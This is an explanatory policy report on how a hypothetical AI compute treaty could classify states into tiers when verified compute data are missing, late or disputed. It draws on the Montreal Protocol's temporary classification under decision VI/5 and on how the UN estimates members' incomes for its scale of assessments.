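# Provisional tier classification when verified AI compute data is unavailable

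## Why an AI treaty may have to classify states without verified data

Provisional tier classification means placing a state in a class of treaty obligations before anyone has verified the figures that determine its class. Any agreement that treats countries differently according to a number, such as national income or tonnes of fish caught, will eventually need it, because some country's figure will be missing, years out of date, or disbelieved by other governments. Officials still have to decide which obligations apply to that country in the meantime.

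A treaty on artificial intelligence would face the same difficulty if it sorted states by AI compute, the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI systems. A tier would be a class of states that have the same obligations because their AI compute falls in the same range, and a threshold would be the figure at which a state moves from one tier to the next. States in the top tier might have to admit inspectors to their data centres, while those in the bottom tier might only have to report a figure each year.

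As of December 2026 no treaty sorts states by compute, so any discussion of such tiers is about how they could be designed. Much of the published work still addresses how governments could check one another. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent the UN's views, describes one scheme under discussion. Developers would notify their host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out computing power would confirm the notification before granting access. The scheme places duties on developers and cloud companies but does not sort states into tiers.

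### How compute is counted and why negotiators might use it

Analysts usually count AI compute in chips of a reference type, most often Nvidia's H100 data-centre processor. A newer chip with twice the capacity counts as two H100-equivalents. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts the capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the company's disclosure that its fleet ran on 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power. The other common unit is operations per second. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train one model, whereas AI compute is a rate. A state can therefore have a lot of AI compute even if no one on its territory has trained a large model.

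Negotiators would care about compute mainly as a proxy for capability, which has no agreed unit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques for looking inside AI models inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party. The board gives several reasons for checking compute. Frontier AI requires it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are conspicuous. Governments can withhold chips but can hardly withhold an algorithm once it has spread. Inspectors can measure operations per second, memory and the connections between machines. Supply is also concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) likewise argues that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical.

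Harack and colleagues make two planning assumptions in the same work that suggest where this stand-in could fail. They assume that better algorithms may drastically raise what a given quantity of compute can do, in which case a threshold fixed in chips would gradually correspond to more capability than its drafters intended. They also assume that developers will be able to spread the training of one large model over many small data centres with little loss, in which case a count of only the largest sites would miss capacity that matters.

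Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports estimates, based on customs records and domestic production data, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. With a distribution this uneven, almost any set of thresholds would put those two countries at the top and most others at the bottom with little dispute. The countries in between, some of which are adding compute quickly, would be harder to classify.

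### Missing, late and disputed figures

Verified data are figures that the treaty's own procedure has checked and accepted, rather than figures that a state has only declared. To verify a declaration, inspectors must confirm both that it is accurate and that it leaves nothing out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks. In one of its scenarios, a state declares the large AI clusters on its territory, and the verifiers then look for any that it omitted.

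Much of the equipment for verifying compute data does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade monitoring on or beside the chips until substantial research and building work is done, though whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware-based checks between rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. It expects any realistic approach to begin with self-reporting, audit trails or both. If so, a tiered treaty signed in the next few years would probably start with every state's classification provisional.

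Data can be missing because a state cannot report or because it will not. If private companies own all of a country's data centres and the law does not require them to disclose how many chips they run, the government has no figure to enter on the treaty's questionnaire. It could not easily work one out from suppliers' accounts either. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) notes that suppliers do not disclose exact sales for most chip types and periods. Another government may know its total but keep it secret for fear of revealing other strategically sensitive information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board accepts that even basic facts about location and capacity could do this. Both governments return a blank questionnaire, so outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart.

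The effect of late data is easiest to see in a company's record, because OpenAI has disclosed its capacity year by year and states have not. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, an increase of about 17 times. If a small state had hosted exactly that fleet, and inspectors had accepted the 2023 figure as correct but had no later figure, their file at the end of 2025 would have shown about 6% of the true amount, even though nobody had lied.

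Ordinary growth is slower but still awkward for a treaty. World AI compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, by a November 2026 estimate from Epoch AI. Suppose a state had a verified 100,000 H100-equivalents in December 2024, and suppose the threshold for the next tier stands at 500,000. If the state kept pace with the world, its compute after *t* years would be 100,000 × 2.6^*t*:

| Date | Compute at 2.6× a year (H100-equivalents) | Tier |
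|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 100,000 | lower |
| December 2025 | 260,000 | lower |
| December 2026 | 676,000 | higher |

The state would have crossed the threshold after about 20 months, in August 2026, while its last verified figure was still a fifth of that level. A state that started at 400,000 would cross in under three months, which is less time than most international bodies would need to circulate a questionnaire.

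The calculation depends heavily on the growth rate, and a state's rate may differ from the world's. At 1.5 times a year, the same state would have reached only 225,000 by December 2026 and would stay in its original tier. The world's rate also changes. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023. An old figure updated with a growth rate is therefore an estimate that a state has good grounds to contest.

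Data can also be disputed, with figures that conflict. The simplest dispute is between a declaration and an outside estimate. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 is about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide mostly because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and everything else. If a state declared 1.1 million and an outside estimate with a similarly wide range centred on 1.6 million, the two figures would fall on opposite sides of a 1.5 million threshold, even though the declaration would be within the estimate's range.

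### The state that hosts, the state that owns and the state that uses

Even perfect measurement would not settle every dispute, because states may agree on how many chips a building holds and still disagree about which country those chips count toward.

The owner and user of AI chips are often different parties. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models. Epoch AI's list of the largest data centres, for example, gives SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 site and Anthropic as its user. Both companies are American, so a treaty would count the site for the United States whether it counted by owner or by user. Sites abroad can be harder to assign. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden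 chill amid a boom’*, and some of the projects there depend on demand from Chinese AI firms. If 200,000 H100-equivalents in the Malaysian state of Johor belonged to an American cloud company and served a Chinese developer, they would be Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use, and each of the three governments could find a reason to leave them out of its own total.

A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 shows how much the choice matters. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies getting around existing restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world,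 that provides significant compute to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May was already based on where the company or its parent has its headquarters.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a score of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, which is a small installation by current standards. Operators must combine the totals for sites that work together as one system. The attribution can also change without the chips moving. If an operator switches from a permitted customer to a Chinese one and exceeds the threshold, the control applies from that moment.

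The rule depends on location and corporate nationality as well as on the user. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the ground that chips might be diverted from there, but exempts qualifying recipients with American headquarters or an American parent. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry raise the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites before public comments close in January 2027, and calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. Singapore's government, quoted in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026), replied that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and said it was reviewing the details with US authorities.

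A government writing export rules can mix tests of location and use, because it is deciding only what its own exporters may do. A treaty that adds up every state's compute would need all its members to use the same test. If one member counted chips by location and another by use, the chips in Johor would be counted twice or not at all. Missing them is the more worrying outcome, because renting capacity in another jurisdiction is a workaround that the UN Scientific Advisory Board already identifies for checks based on hardware location.

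### Who pays for a wrong tier

Poor data will put some states in the wrong tier. A state placed too high takes on duties it does not owe. It has to pay for reports and inspections, may have to limit what it builds, and may reveal information about its industry or armed forces that cannot be made secret again. Placing a state too low harms the other members, because they accepted limits or scrutiny on the understanding that comparable states would too, and this state is now exempt.

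If a state near a threshold stays in the lower tier when it reports nothing, it has a reason not to report. One remedy is to place states that don't report in the higher tier. There is a decent argument for this, because a state placed too high has a motive to correct the error and usually has the best access to the evidence. When a state is placed too low, the other members who are harmed have the motive but not the evidence. The argument is much weaker for a state that has no figure to report, since it would carry heavy duties because it lacks a statistical office. The argument would also reverse if a higher tier brought advantages, such as more votes in the treaty's council, since a state might then prefer to have its compute overestimated.

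### The terms and the four questions

The last verified figure for the state in the growth example, 100,000 H100-equivalents, dates from 2024. A technical body, the secretariat or expert group that makes estimates and proposes a classification, would consider its case. The state's provisional tier is the one it holds until verified data settle its classification. A default tier applies automatically when nothing usable is known or reported. The two can be the same, but a provisional tier may also rest on an estimate made specifically for this state.

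Suppose the technical body concludes that the state now has between 350,000 and 600,000 H100-equivalents, and the threshold is still 500,000. The midpoint, 475,000, keeps the state in the lower tier. A conservative estimate is deliberately set toward the end of the range that does not benefit the party with missing data. If higher tiers carry heavier duties, that is the top end, 600,000, which moves the state into the higher tier.

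The burden of proof determines which side loses if nobody can establish a disputed fact. If the state bears the burden, unresolved doubt about those 500,000 puts it in the higher tier, but if the technical body bears it, the state stays in its current tier. An adverse inference is a finding against a party based on its failure to supply information it holds. Unlike a conservative estimate, it depends on the party's conduct, so it could apply to the government that keeps its total secret but not to the one that never had a total.

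Perhaps two years later, inspectors establish that the state had 300,000 all along. Retroactive correction means changing a past classification, payment or obligation when better figures become available. The treaty's members could refund a contribution the state had overpaid, but they could not undo an inspection.

Negotiators have dealt with versions of this problem for ozone-depleting chemicals, national income, greenhouse gases, trade and fish catches. The same four questions apply to each case: what status the state has in the meantime, who must prove what, who makes the estimate, and what officials correct once better figures come in.

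## The Montreal Protocol: temporary classification of countries without data

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the closest precedent for provisional tiers. It uses a number to sort states into two classes with different duties. For years, its secretariat had to classify countries without knowing that number.

*Issues Relating to the Reclassification of Developing Country Parties* (1993), a note to governments from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, quotes the treaty's test for classifying developing countries, which is in Article 5. A developing country belongs to the class with lighter obligations if it consumes less than 0.3 kg per person a year of the chemicals on the treaty's first list, which are five CFCs, used mostly for cooling and in aerosol sprays, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Countries in this class can delay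 the treaty's controls by ten years and draw on the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs of giving up the chemicals. All other members, including developing countries above the threshold, follow the earlier timetable and pay into the Fund.

Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, gives the formula for consumption as production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. A developing country with two million people could consume just under 600 weighted tonnes a year and stay in the lighter class. A government that had never counted its imports could not calculate its consumption, but it still had to report figures for the base year, 1986, within three months of joining, and each year's consumption within nine months of the end of that year.

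### A strict rule and a looser practice

At first, the Parties, the states that have joined the treaty, allowed no country Article 5 treatment until complete data showed that it was below 0.3 kg. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/10*, which they adopted in 1990, the Secretariat was to publish one list of developing countries whose complete data put them in the lighter class, and another of countries that appeared to qualify but had sent incomplete or estimated data. Countries on the second list received no benefits from being on it.

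By September 1993, according to its note of that year, the Secretariat was circulating a monthly list of countries it had temporarily placed in the lighter class, based on either their own incomplete data or information from other sources. The second ground went beyond the 1990 decision, which had covered only countries that had sent some data. The Fund was also considering projects from these countries, since the Secretariat asked in the note whether the Fund should continue to do so. This more generous approach made practical sense because applying the 1990 rule strictly would have denied Fund projects to countries that were too poorly staffed to count their chemicals.

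The Secretariat's estimates also disadvantaged some countries. Nine developing countries were in the heavier class in 1993. Four of them (Brunei Darussalam, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) had sent no data, and the Secretariat had placed them there using its own information. Victor found that the Implementation Committee, the small group of governments that handles compliance, never reviewed or challenged the Secretariat's estimates, although a separate group of experts looked at some borderline countries.

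Wrongly admitting a country to the lighter class could cost the other members far more than losing its contribution to the Fund. The nine countries together owed 2.6% of the Fund's contributions, and their unpaid bills for 1991 to 1993 came to about $2.7 million. The Fund's secretariat estimated that if all nine moved to the lighter class and asked for help, the cost would be about $450 million, plus $186 million for closing production plants in the Republic of Korea.

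Malta and Bahrain were in the heavier class, and the Parties had fixed their contributions through 1993. Early that year, both submitted late figures showing that they had qualified for the lighter class since 1991. Malta had paid about $28,000 over three years, while Bahrain had paid nothing and owed about $69,000. If they had reported their 1991 figures by the deadline of 30 September 1992, the Parties might have left them off the list of contributors at their meeting that November. By the time the figures arrived, it was too late to collect the missing money for 1993 from other countries.

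Jordan's case was more awkward because Jordan itself had made the original error. In 1991 the Secretariat proposed putting Jordan in the heavier class based on Jordan's own data. Jordan objected that the data were wrong, the Parties gave it time to submit better data, and it ended up in the lighter class. Two years later the Secretariat suggested treating this as the last exception. It would still accept corrections for the sake of accuracy, but it thought it fair that no country should gain a financial or other advantage from correcting its own data.

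Complying with the protocol could also change a country's class. Countries in the heavier class had to phase out most of the chemicals by 1996, which would bring their consumption below 0.3 kg and qualify them for the lighter class. The Secretariat might not learn of this until nine months after the end of that year, when the Parties had already fixed the country's contributions. A compute treaty that capped the chips of its top tier could have the same problem, with states leaving the tier because they had obeyed its limits.

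At the Parties' meeting in Bangkok in November 1993, the head of the UN Environment Programme complained that late reports hindered timely monitoring and decisions, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. The Parties adopted decision V/4, which the Secretariat's *Definitions and classification* lists as covering both the classification of developing countries in the heavier class and their later reclassification. The arguments over principle continued the next summer.

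### The 1994 debate

In July 1994, delegates met in Nairobi to prepare the next Meeting of the Parties. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Tenth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1994) records that one delegate counted 34 countries with a temporary classification. That was about a quarter of the 137 states that had joined the Protocol. The delegate thought many of the 34 would fully meet the test if their data came in, but opposed further temporary classifications because it was unclear whether the remaining countries were similar. A Secretariat official acknowledged that a few classifications had proved wrong, some because the country used more than the threshold and some because it used less.

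Several delegates asked for a time limit. One argued that countries should not benefit from reporting late or not reporting, but that incomplete or estimated data might be acceptable. Some doubted that the Secretariat could keep classifying countries that sent no data. The harshest suggestion was to treat persistent non-reporters as if they were outside the treaty, so that other members could suspend trade with them. The president of the Implementation Committee replied that only the formal non-compliance procedure could find a country in breach.

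Whether leniency was reasonable depends largely on how many of the countries that had not reported data were really below 0.3 kg. If nearly all were, removing their status would mostly have penalized countries that qualified for it. The Secretariat reported "few" errors, which suggests that nearly all were. But it could discover an error only when a country eventually reported, and the countries that never reported may have been different.

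The Implementation Committee had discussed the same questions the day before. It agreed that temporary classification should continue, and it raised the idea of a time limit. It also agreed that a country's status on the day the Fund approved a project should decide whether funding continued. Members accepted that countries should be able to correct their figures, but they did not agree on whether a correction could change a country's class. Victor reports that some members strongly favoured protective rules because they sensed that countries had manipulated data to get below the threshold.

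The meeting's chairman turned all this into draft principles. The Committee's president worried that they loosened the 1990 rule. The chairman replied that the duty to report had not changed and that he was trying to deal with a difficult situation.

### What decision VI/5 provides

The Parties adopted the principles, with changes, later in 1994. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5* has five numbered paragraphs.

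Under paragraph 1, the Secretariat continues to classify developing countries temporarily, in either class, using the information available to it. The paragraph settled the legal doubt left by the 1990 rule. In July, one delegate had understood "information" to mean the country's own incomplete figures, with outside sources only as support, but the final wording does not include this restriction. Temporary classification is subject to three conditions.

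First, the Secretariat encourages these countries to ask the Implementation Committee and the Executive Committee, which runs the Fund, for help with their data.

The second is the time limit on the lighter status, which a country could hold for two years from the adoption of the decision. After that it had to report, unless it had sought help from the two committees, in which case it could have up to two more years. There was no limit for a country that the Secretariat had put in the heavier class on an estimate, presumably because it had every reason to send better figures. Because the two years ran from the decision's adoption, it was also unclear what limit applied to countries that joined the treaty later.

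The third condition set a shorter deadline for countries that had received help. Once the Executive Committee had approved a country's programme for phasing out the chemicals and money for the institutions to run it, the country had one year to report its base-year data. If it failed, it lost the lighter status unless a Meeting of the Parties decided otherwise. If approval came in March 1995, for example, the data were due in March 1996, well before the two-year limit. The Parties thus gave a country the benefit of the doubt about its consumption while it lacked the means to measure it, and required it to show its consumption with data within a year of approving money for those means.

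Under paragraph 2, the Fund would keep paying for a project it had approved while a country was temporarily in the lighter class, even if data later moved the country to the heavier class. It would approve no new projects while the country was in the heavier class. This made temporary status useful, because a government or factory owner could start work without fearing that later data would end the funding. It also meant that the Fund would bear the cost of the Secretariat's mistakes.

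Under paragraph 3, a country may correct its data for a given year, with an explanatory note, but the correction cannot change its class for that year. The Secretariat had proposed a similar principle after Jordan's case. The rule allows the record to become more accurate while removing most of the reason to falsify it, but a country that made an honest mistake must keep the class based on its original data for that year.

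Under paragraph 4, if a country starts in the heavier class and later moves to the lighter one, the Parties disregard its outstanding contributions, but only for the years in which it is in the lighter class. The country may also use what remains of the ten-year delay. The decision does not provide for refunds, whereas the EU recalculates past budget contributions when national income figures change. The decision would therefore cancel the debts of a country in Bahrain's position, but a country in Malta's position had none to cancel. The Secretariat had warned in 1993 that any principle might have to apply equitably to countries that had paid and those that had not.

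Paragraph 5 exempts these reclassified countries from contributing to the Fund but urges them not to ask it to finance their national programmes. It makes an exception for a country whose first classification was based on incomplete data and turned out to be wrong once the data were complete. This most naturally means that such a country can ask for Fund money like any other member of the lighter class.

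Paragraphs 3 and 5 treat two similar mistakes differently. Suppose two countries each consumed 0.25 kg per person in 1993. One reported 0.35 kg by mistake and went into the heavier class. The other reported nothing, and the Secretariat estimated 0.35 kg. When the correct figures arrive, the first country stays in the heavier class for 1993, but the second can show that its classification was wrong from the start. That seems hard on the country that tried to report, although it made its own error, while the Secretariat made the error for the other country.

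Most of the changes between July and the final text made the rules easier on countries without data:

| Point | Draft of July 1994 | Decision VI/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extension after the first two years | no maximum | at most two more years |
| Data due within a year of programme approval | all data that the Protocol requires | base-year data only |
| Failure to meet that deadline | loss of status | loss of status, unless the Parties decide otherwise |
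| Remainder of the ten-year delay | available, but countries encouraged not to use it | available |
| Fund money after reclassification | a disputed phrase would have barred it | countries urged not to ask for money for national programmes |

### Deadlines and help with counting

Victor followed the Implementation Committee's work up to December 1995. In 1994, 51 developing countries had overdue baseline data, compared with nine countries in the heavier class. The Committee began inviting the countries with the worst reporting records to explain themselves. It summoned 16 countries in two rounds, and about half of those it questioned brought data or sent it shortly before the meeting.

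The Committee used the threat in decision VI/5 once in this period, and it worked quickly. Mauritania had persistently failed to report its baseline, so the Committee recommended withdrawing its Article 5 status. Within days, as the Parties were about to adopt a decision to do so, Mauritania sent the data. A single case can't show how often such threats would work. Mauritania could evidently produce its figures in a few days, so the threat only had to overcome delay or inattention. It would have been much less effective against a government that had no figures to send.

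Victor thinks money influenced those governments more than the Committee did. The Fund's country programmes usually paid someone, often an outside consultant, to collect or estimate the baseline, and every developing country with a long-standing programme had reported by 1995. The Committee also made blank returns harder to excuse by reminding countries that an estimate would satisfy the duty if they had no real data, which a few may not have known.

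Overall, however, the number of countries whose baseline data for the core chemicals was more than two years overdue rose from nine on the 1994 list to 15 on the 1995 list. Only three countries were on both lists, so most of those on the 1994 list did report eventually, while others became more than two years late. The effects of aid and threats are hard to separate, because the strongest threat applied only to countries that had received aid.

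Decision VI/5 had little effect on annual reporting. Its one-year deadline applied only to base-year data, so countries could keep their status even if their later reports were missing. In 1994 a third of the Parties had not reported for 1992, and a year later about half had not reported for 1993. Such gaps would be a serious weakness in a compute treaty, because a two-year-old compute figure could be far too low. CFC consumption changed slowly enough for an old baseline to remain informative. Victor suggested making aid depend on annual data too, with a grace period of two or three years. He also warned that broad use of such conditions could drive countries out of the treaty, and that the conditions do not affect countries that take no money from the Fund.

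Nine years after the decision, some countries still had temporary status. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2003) refers to eight countries that the Secretariat had listed as temporarily in the lighter class because they had never reported any data. Three had since reported and could move to permanent status. The Parties had earlier pressed the countries with temporary status for data in Decision XIV/14. At the end of 2003 they reviewed the results and, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/17*, thanked Cambodia, Nauru, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Suriname for reporting, which ended their temporary classification. Cape Verde, Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia had still reported no data.

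All four had received help with data collection, though many had joined the treaty only recently. The Parties found them in breach of their reporting duties, urged them to report as quickly as possible and asked the Committee to look at their cases again. The Parties set no date for withdrawing the lighter status. Perhaps they saw little harm in this, since the countries were small or poor and unlikely to be consuming much. Their decision suggests that a two-year limit won't end a provisional classification by itself. If ending one requires a new political decision each time, governments may prefer to send another reminder.

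### Corrections near the threshold

According to Victor, five developing countries were over the 0.3 kg threshold in 1995: Cyprus, Kuwait, Lebanon, Slovenia and the United Arab Emirates. Cyprus and Slovenia, which both wanted to join the European Union, were willing to comply without the lighter status. The Emirates had not even sent its baseline data. Kuwait and Lebanon corrected their figures and dropped back below the threshold.

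Kuwait said that its halon data contained a typing error. Lebanon disputed its population figure, not its consumption. The Secretariat normally calculated consumption per person using the UN's mid-year population estimate, a practice the Committee had approved, but Lebanon submitted World Bank estimates that differed. The Committee advised that the Secretariat had to use the country's figures when the two conflicted. Near a threshold, the choice of population estimate can determine a country's classification. For example, a country that consumes 960 weighted tonnes is over the limit with a population of 3 million (0.32 kg per person) but under it with 3.4 million (0.28 kg per person).

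Both corrections may have been right, but nobody established whether they were. The Secretariat checked whether incoming figures looked reasonable and wrote to the country if they did not, but neither it nor any government ever formally questioned the truth of a report. The Committee had the power to check figures but had never used it, and spent its time on missing data. In 2003 the Secretariat still described its approach as accepting reports at face value and in good faith.

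These two cases are also hard to reconcile with paragraph 3 of decision VI/5, which did not allow a correction to change a country's class for the year in question. Kuwait might have had an argument under the exception in paragraph 5, because the Secretariat had first put it in the heavier class without any data from it. Lebanon objected to the population figure used as the denominator, and the decision does not mention population. In a compute treaty, the equivalent dispute might be over how many H100-equivalents a new chip counts for, so the rule on corrections would have to cover conversion factors as well as the number of chips.

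The Parties later became much stricter about changes to baselines, the past levels from which countries must make their cuts. A country's baseline affects what it may consume for decades. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's summary of decisions XIII/15 and XV/19, a country that wants to change its baseline must submit its request and supporting documents to the Implementation Committee. The Committee works with the Secretariat and the Executive Committee to confirm that the change is justified, and the Parties make the final decision.

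Armenia's recent request to revise its HFC figures for the baseline years 2020 to 2022 shows how demanding this can be. HFCs are refrigerants that the Parties later added to the treaty. Armenia said that its first figures had missed some imports because goods from the Eurasian Economic Union, a single customs territory, left no customs information and buyers who ordered online had no formal paperwork. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) records that Armenia eventually produced, in confidence, one importer's invoice, which covered 33 of the 249 tonnes it wanted to add for one of the years. In July 2025 the Committee found Armenia's evidence insufficient, as it had at its previous meeting.

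The Committee reached the same view later that year but offered Armenia another option. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, Armenia could send the missing evidence, preferably by 31 March 2026, or ask for the baseline years to be included in a verification of its HFC consumption and then keep or revise its request based on the result. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) show that the Parties approved baseline changes for eleven other countries that November, but not for Armenia. Armenia was also one of four Parties, out of 198, that had not reported their 2024 data by the end of October.

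The Committee accepted letters from the national ozone offices of Tuvalu and Vanuatu in place of missing records. One of Tuvalu's importers had gone out of business, and some companies in Vanuatu had lost their records in the 2024 earthquake. The quantities were tiny, at most 800 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year for Tuvalu. Nigeria, which wanted to raise its 2020 figure fivefold to 13.3 million tonnes, produced invoices for all its changes. Accepting a letter seems sensible when a state cannot produce records, provided that a small error cannot move it across a threshold.

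In July 2025 the Committee also stopped countries from labelling their own data provisional, as a growing number had done. It agreed that every figure would count as submitted until the country changed it through the proper channel. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat reports the objections that nobody could judge compliance from figures that were not final, and that a country could use the label to get round the procedure for changing a baseline. Côte d'Ivoire had already withdrawn its provisional HFC figures to wait for a survey, which left it with no figure for 2023 and in breach of its duty to report.

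Decision VI/5 still applies to ordinary annual figures, so a country can correct them with just an explanatory note. This carries limited risk as long as a correction cannot change the country's class for that year. A compute treaty that let corrected figures move a state to a lower tier immediately would need checks closer to those Armenia faced.

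## The UN scale of assessments: estimating income for states that do not report

The United Nations divides its budget among 193 members by a formula, and the shares must add up to 100%, so it needs an income figure for every member for every year, whether or not the member has supplied one. It has no temporary list for members' incomes like the Montreal Protocol's, on which countries could spend years without reporting any figures.

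The resulting table of percentages is the scale of assessments. It applies to the UN's regular budget, which is $3.45 billion for 2026 (UN News, *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026*, 2025). The Statistics Division of the UN Secretariat compiles the income data. The Committee on Contributions, which has 18 members and meets each June, reviews the data, settles doubtful cases and advises the General Assembly, which sets the scale. The Committee also advises on rates for new members and on appeals (United Nations, *Committee on Contributions*). The Assembly approved the current scale, for 2025 to 2027, in December 2024.

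The calculation starts with each member's share of the world's gross national income (GNI), the total income of a country's residents, including what they earn abroad. Under the rules in the United Nations' *Regular budget and working capital fund*, the Division averages income over three years (2020 to 2022 for the current scale) and over six years (2017 to 2022), applies the formula to each average and takes the midpoint of the two results. The formula deducts part of the external debt of countries that the World Bank does not class as high-income. It then cuts the share of each member whose income per person is below the world average, by 80% of the percentage shortfall. A country with a fifth of the average income per person is 80% short, so its share falls by 64%. Members above the average make up the difference.

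The formula's final step sets limits so that no member pays less than 0.001% or more than 22%, and no least developed country (a UN category) pays more than 0.01%. Each 0.001% cost a member $31,509 in 2024.

### Filling the blanks

Each year the Division sends a questionnaire to every member's statistical office. Under the procedure in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024), it contacts any country that has not answered in full. It then looks for official figures in the country's own publications, at the UN's regional commissions, at the IMF and at the World Bank. If it still has no figure, it makes its own estimate. (The IMF has gaps of its own to fill when it calculates its members' quotas.)

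By June 2024 the figures for the 193 members came from these sources:

| Year of income | Questionnaire | IMF or World Bank | Other official source | Division's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 147 | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 144 | 43 | 2 | 4 |
| 2020 | 133 | 48 | 2 | 10 |
| 2021 | 124 | 50 | 2 | 17 |
| 2022 | 104 | 51 | 2 | 36 |

Most of the Division's estimates fill in for late data, since it had to estimate 36 incomes for 2022 but only four for 2017. In most of the 36 cases, the Division had an official figure for gross domestic product and had to estimate only the income flowing in and out of the country. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2017) shows a larger gap, with 48 estimates for 2015, the latest year at the time.

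The Division publishes two databases. One contains the official figures that members sent in. The scale uses the other, which brings every country up to date and includes the estimates. The formula gives estimates the same weight as official figures, and the method adds no upward margin when a member fails to report. The Committee's only response to late reporters is to recommend that the Assembly call on them to report on time.

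The Division is stricter about debt, which lowers a member's rate. Most debt figures come from the World Bank, but in 2024 its database did not cover 11 members that qualified for the deduction. Three of them supplied figures when the UN asked. For those that did not respond, the Division made an estimate only if the member had previously supplied a figure for at least one year of the base period. The others went without the deduction, although several already paid the minimum and so lost nothing. In effect, the UN will estimate the contribution of a member that does not report, but a member that wants relief has to supply at least some evidence. This seems sensible, because otherwise a member could gain by withholding its debt figures and hoping for a generous estimate.

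### A better measure with worse data

The Committee would ideally use gross national disposable income (GNDI) instead of GNI. In 1995 a working group of governments agreed that GNDI was in theory the best measure of capacity to pay. GNDI is GNI plus net current transfers, which include the money that migrants send home. If a country has a GNI of $20 billion and receives a net $4 billion in transfers, its GNDI is $24 billion, so GNI understates its means by a sixth.

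The obstacle to switching to GNDI is missing data. By June 2024, 131 members had supplied GNDI for 2017, but only 65 had done so for 2022. The members missing for 2017 together paid 2.9% of the budget, so the lasting gaps are mostly among small contributors. Those missing for 2022 paid 60.8%, so they must have included some of the largest. If the Committee had switched to GNDI, the Division would have needed other sources for the 2022 figures of 128 members, compared with 89 for GNI.

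The Committee on Contributions could not use gross national disposable income (GNDI) only for the members that report it, because a country that receives large remittances would then pay more if it reported them than if it did not. In 2017 the Committee still considered GNDI not feasible. According to the summary of its June 2025 session on the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* page, it again recommended gross national income (GNI) for the scale and asked the General Assembly to encourage members to submit GNDI.

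Drafters of a compute treaty might face a similar choice between counting installed chips, which outsiders can partly check, and measuring how much of that capacity AI work uses. The second measure might suit the treaty's purpose better, but few states could report it.

### Exchange rates for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela

Members report income in their own currencies, so the choice of exchange rate can matter as much as the income figure. The Division normally uses the annual average rate that each country's monetary authority gives the IMF. The UN calls all of these market exchange rates, although some are official rates set by governments. If a government holds its official rate steady while prices rise sharply, the country's income in dollars also rises sharply, without a matching rise in real income.

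The Committee uses two tests to find such cases. In the first, the growth factor of a country's income per person, in dollars, should be between 0.67 and 1.5 times the world's. If world income per person grew by a factor of 1.1, for example, the normal range would run from about 0.74 to 1.65. In the second, an index of how far a country's exchange rate has moved in line with its inflation should be between 0.8 and 1.2 times the average for all members. The Committee treats the tests only as a guide to which countries to examine.

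In 2024 the tests identified Angola, Iran, Lebanon, South Sudan, Sudan, Venezuela and Yemen. The Committee compared each country's income at the market exchange rate, at the operational rate the UN uses for its own accounts, and at several rates adjusted for inflation. The choice of rate made no material difference for Angola and Yemen. Lebanon's income was much higher at the market rate than at any of the others. Venezuela had a market rate only for 2017, so the Committee had to use a different rate for the later years.

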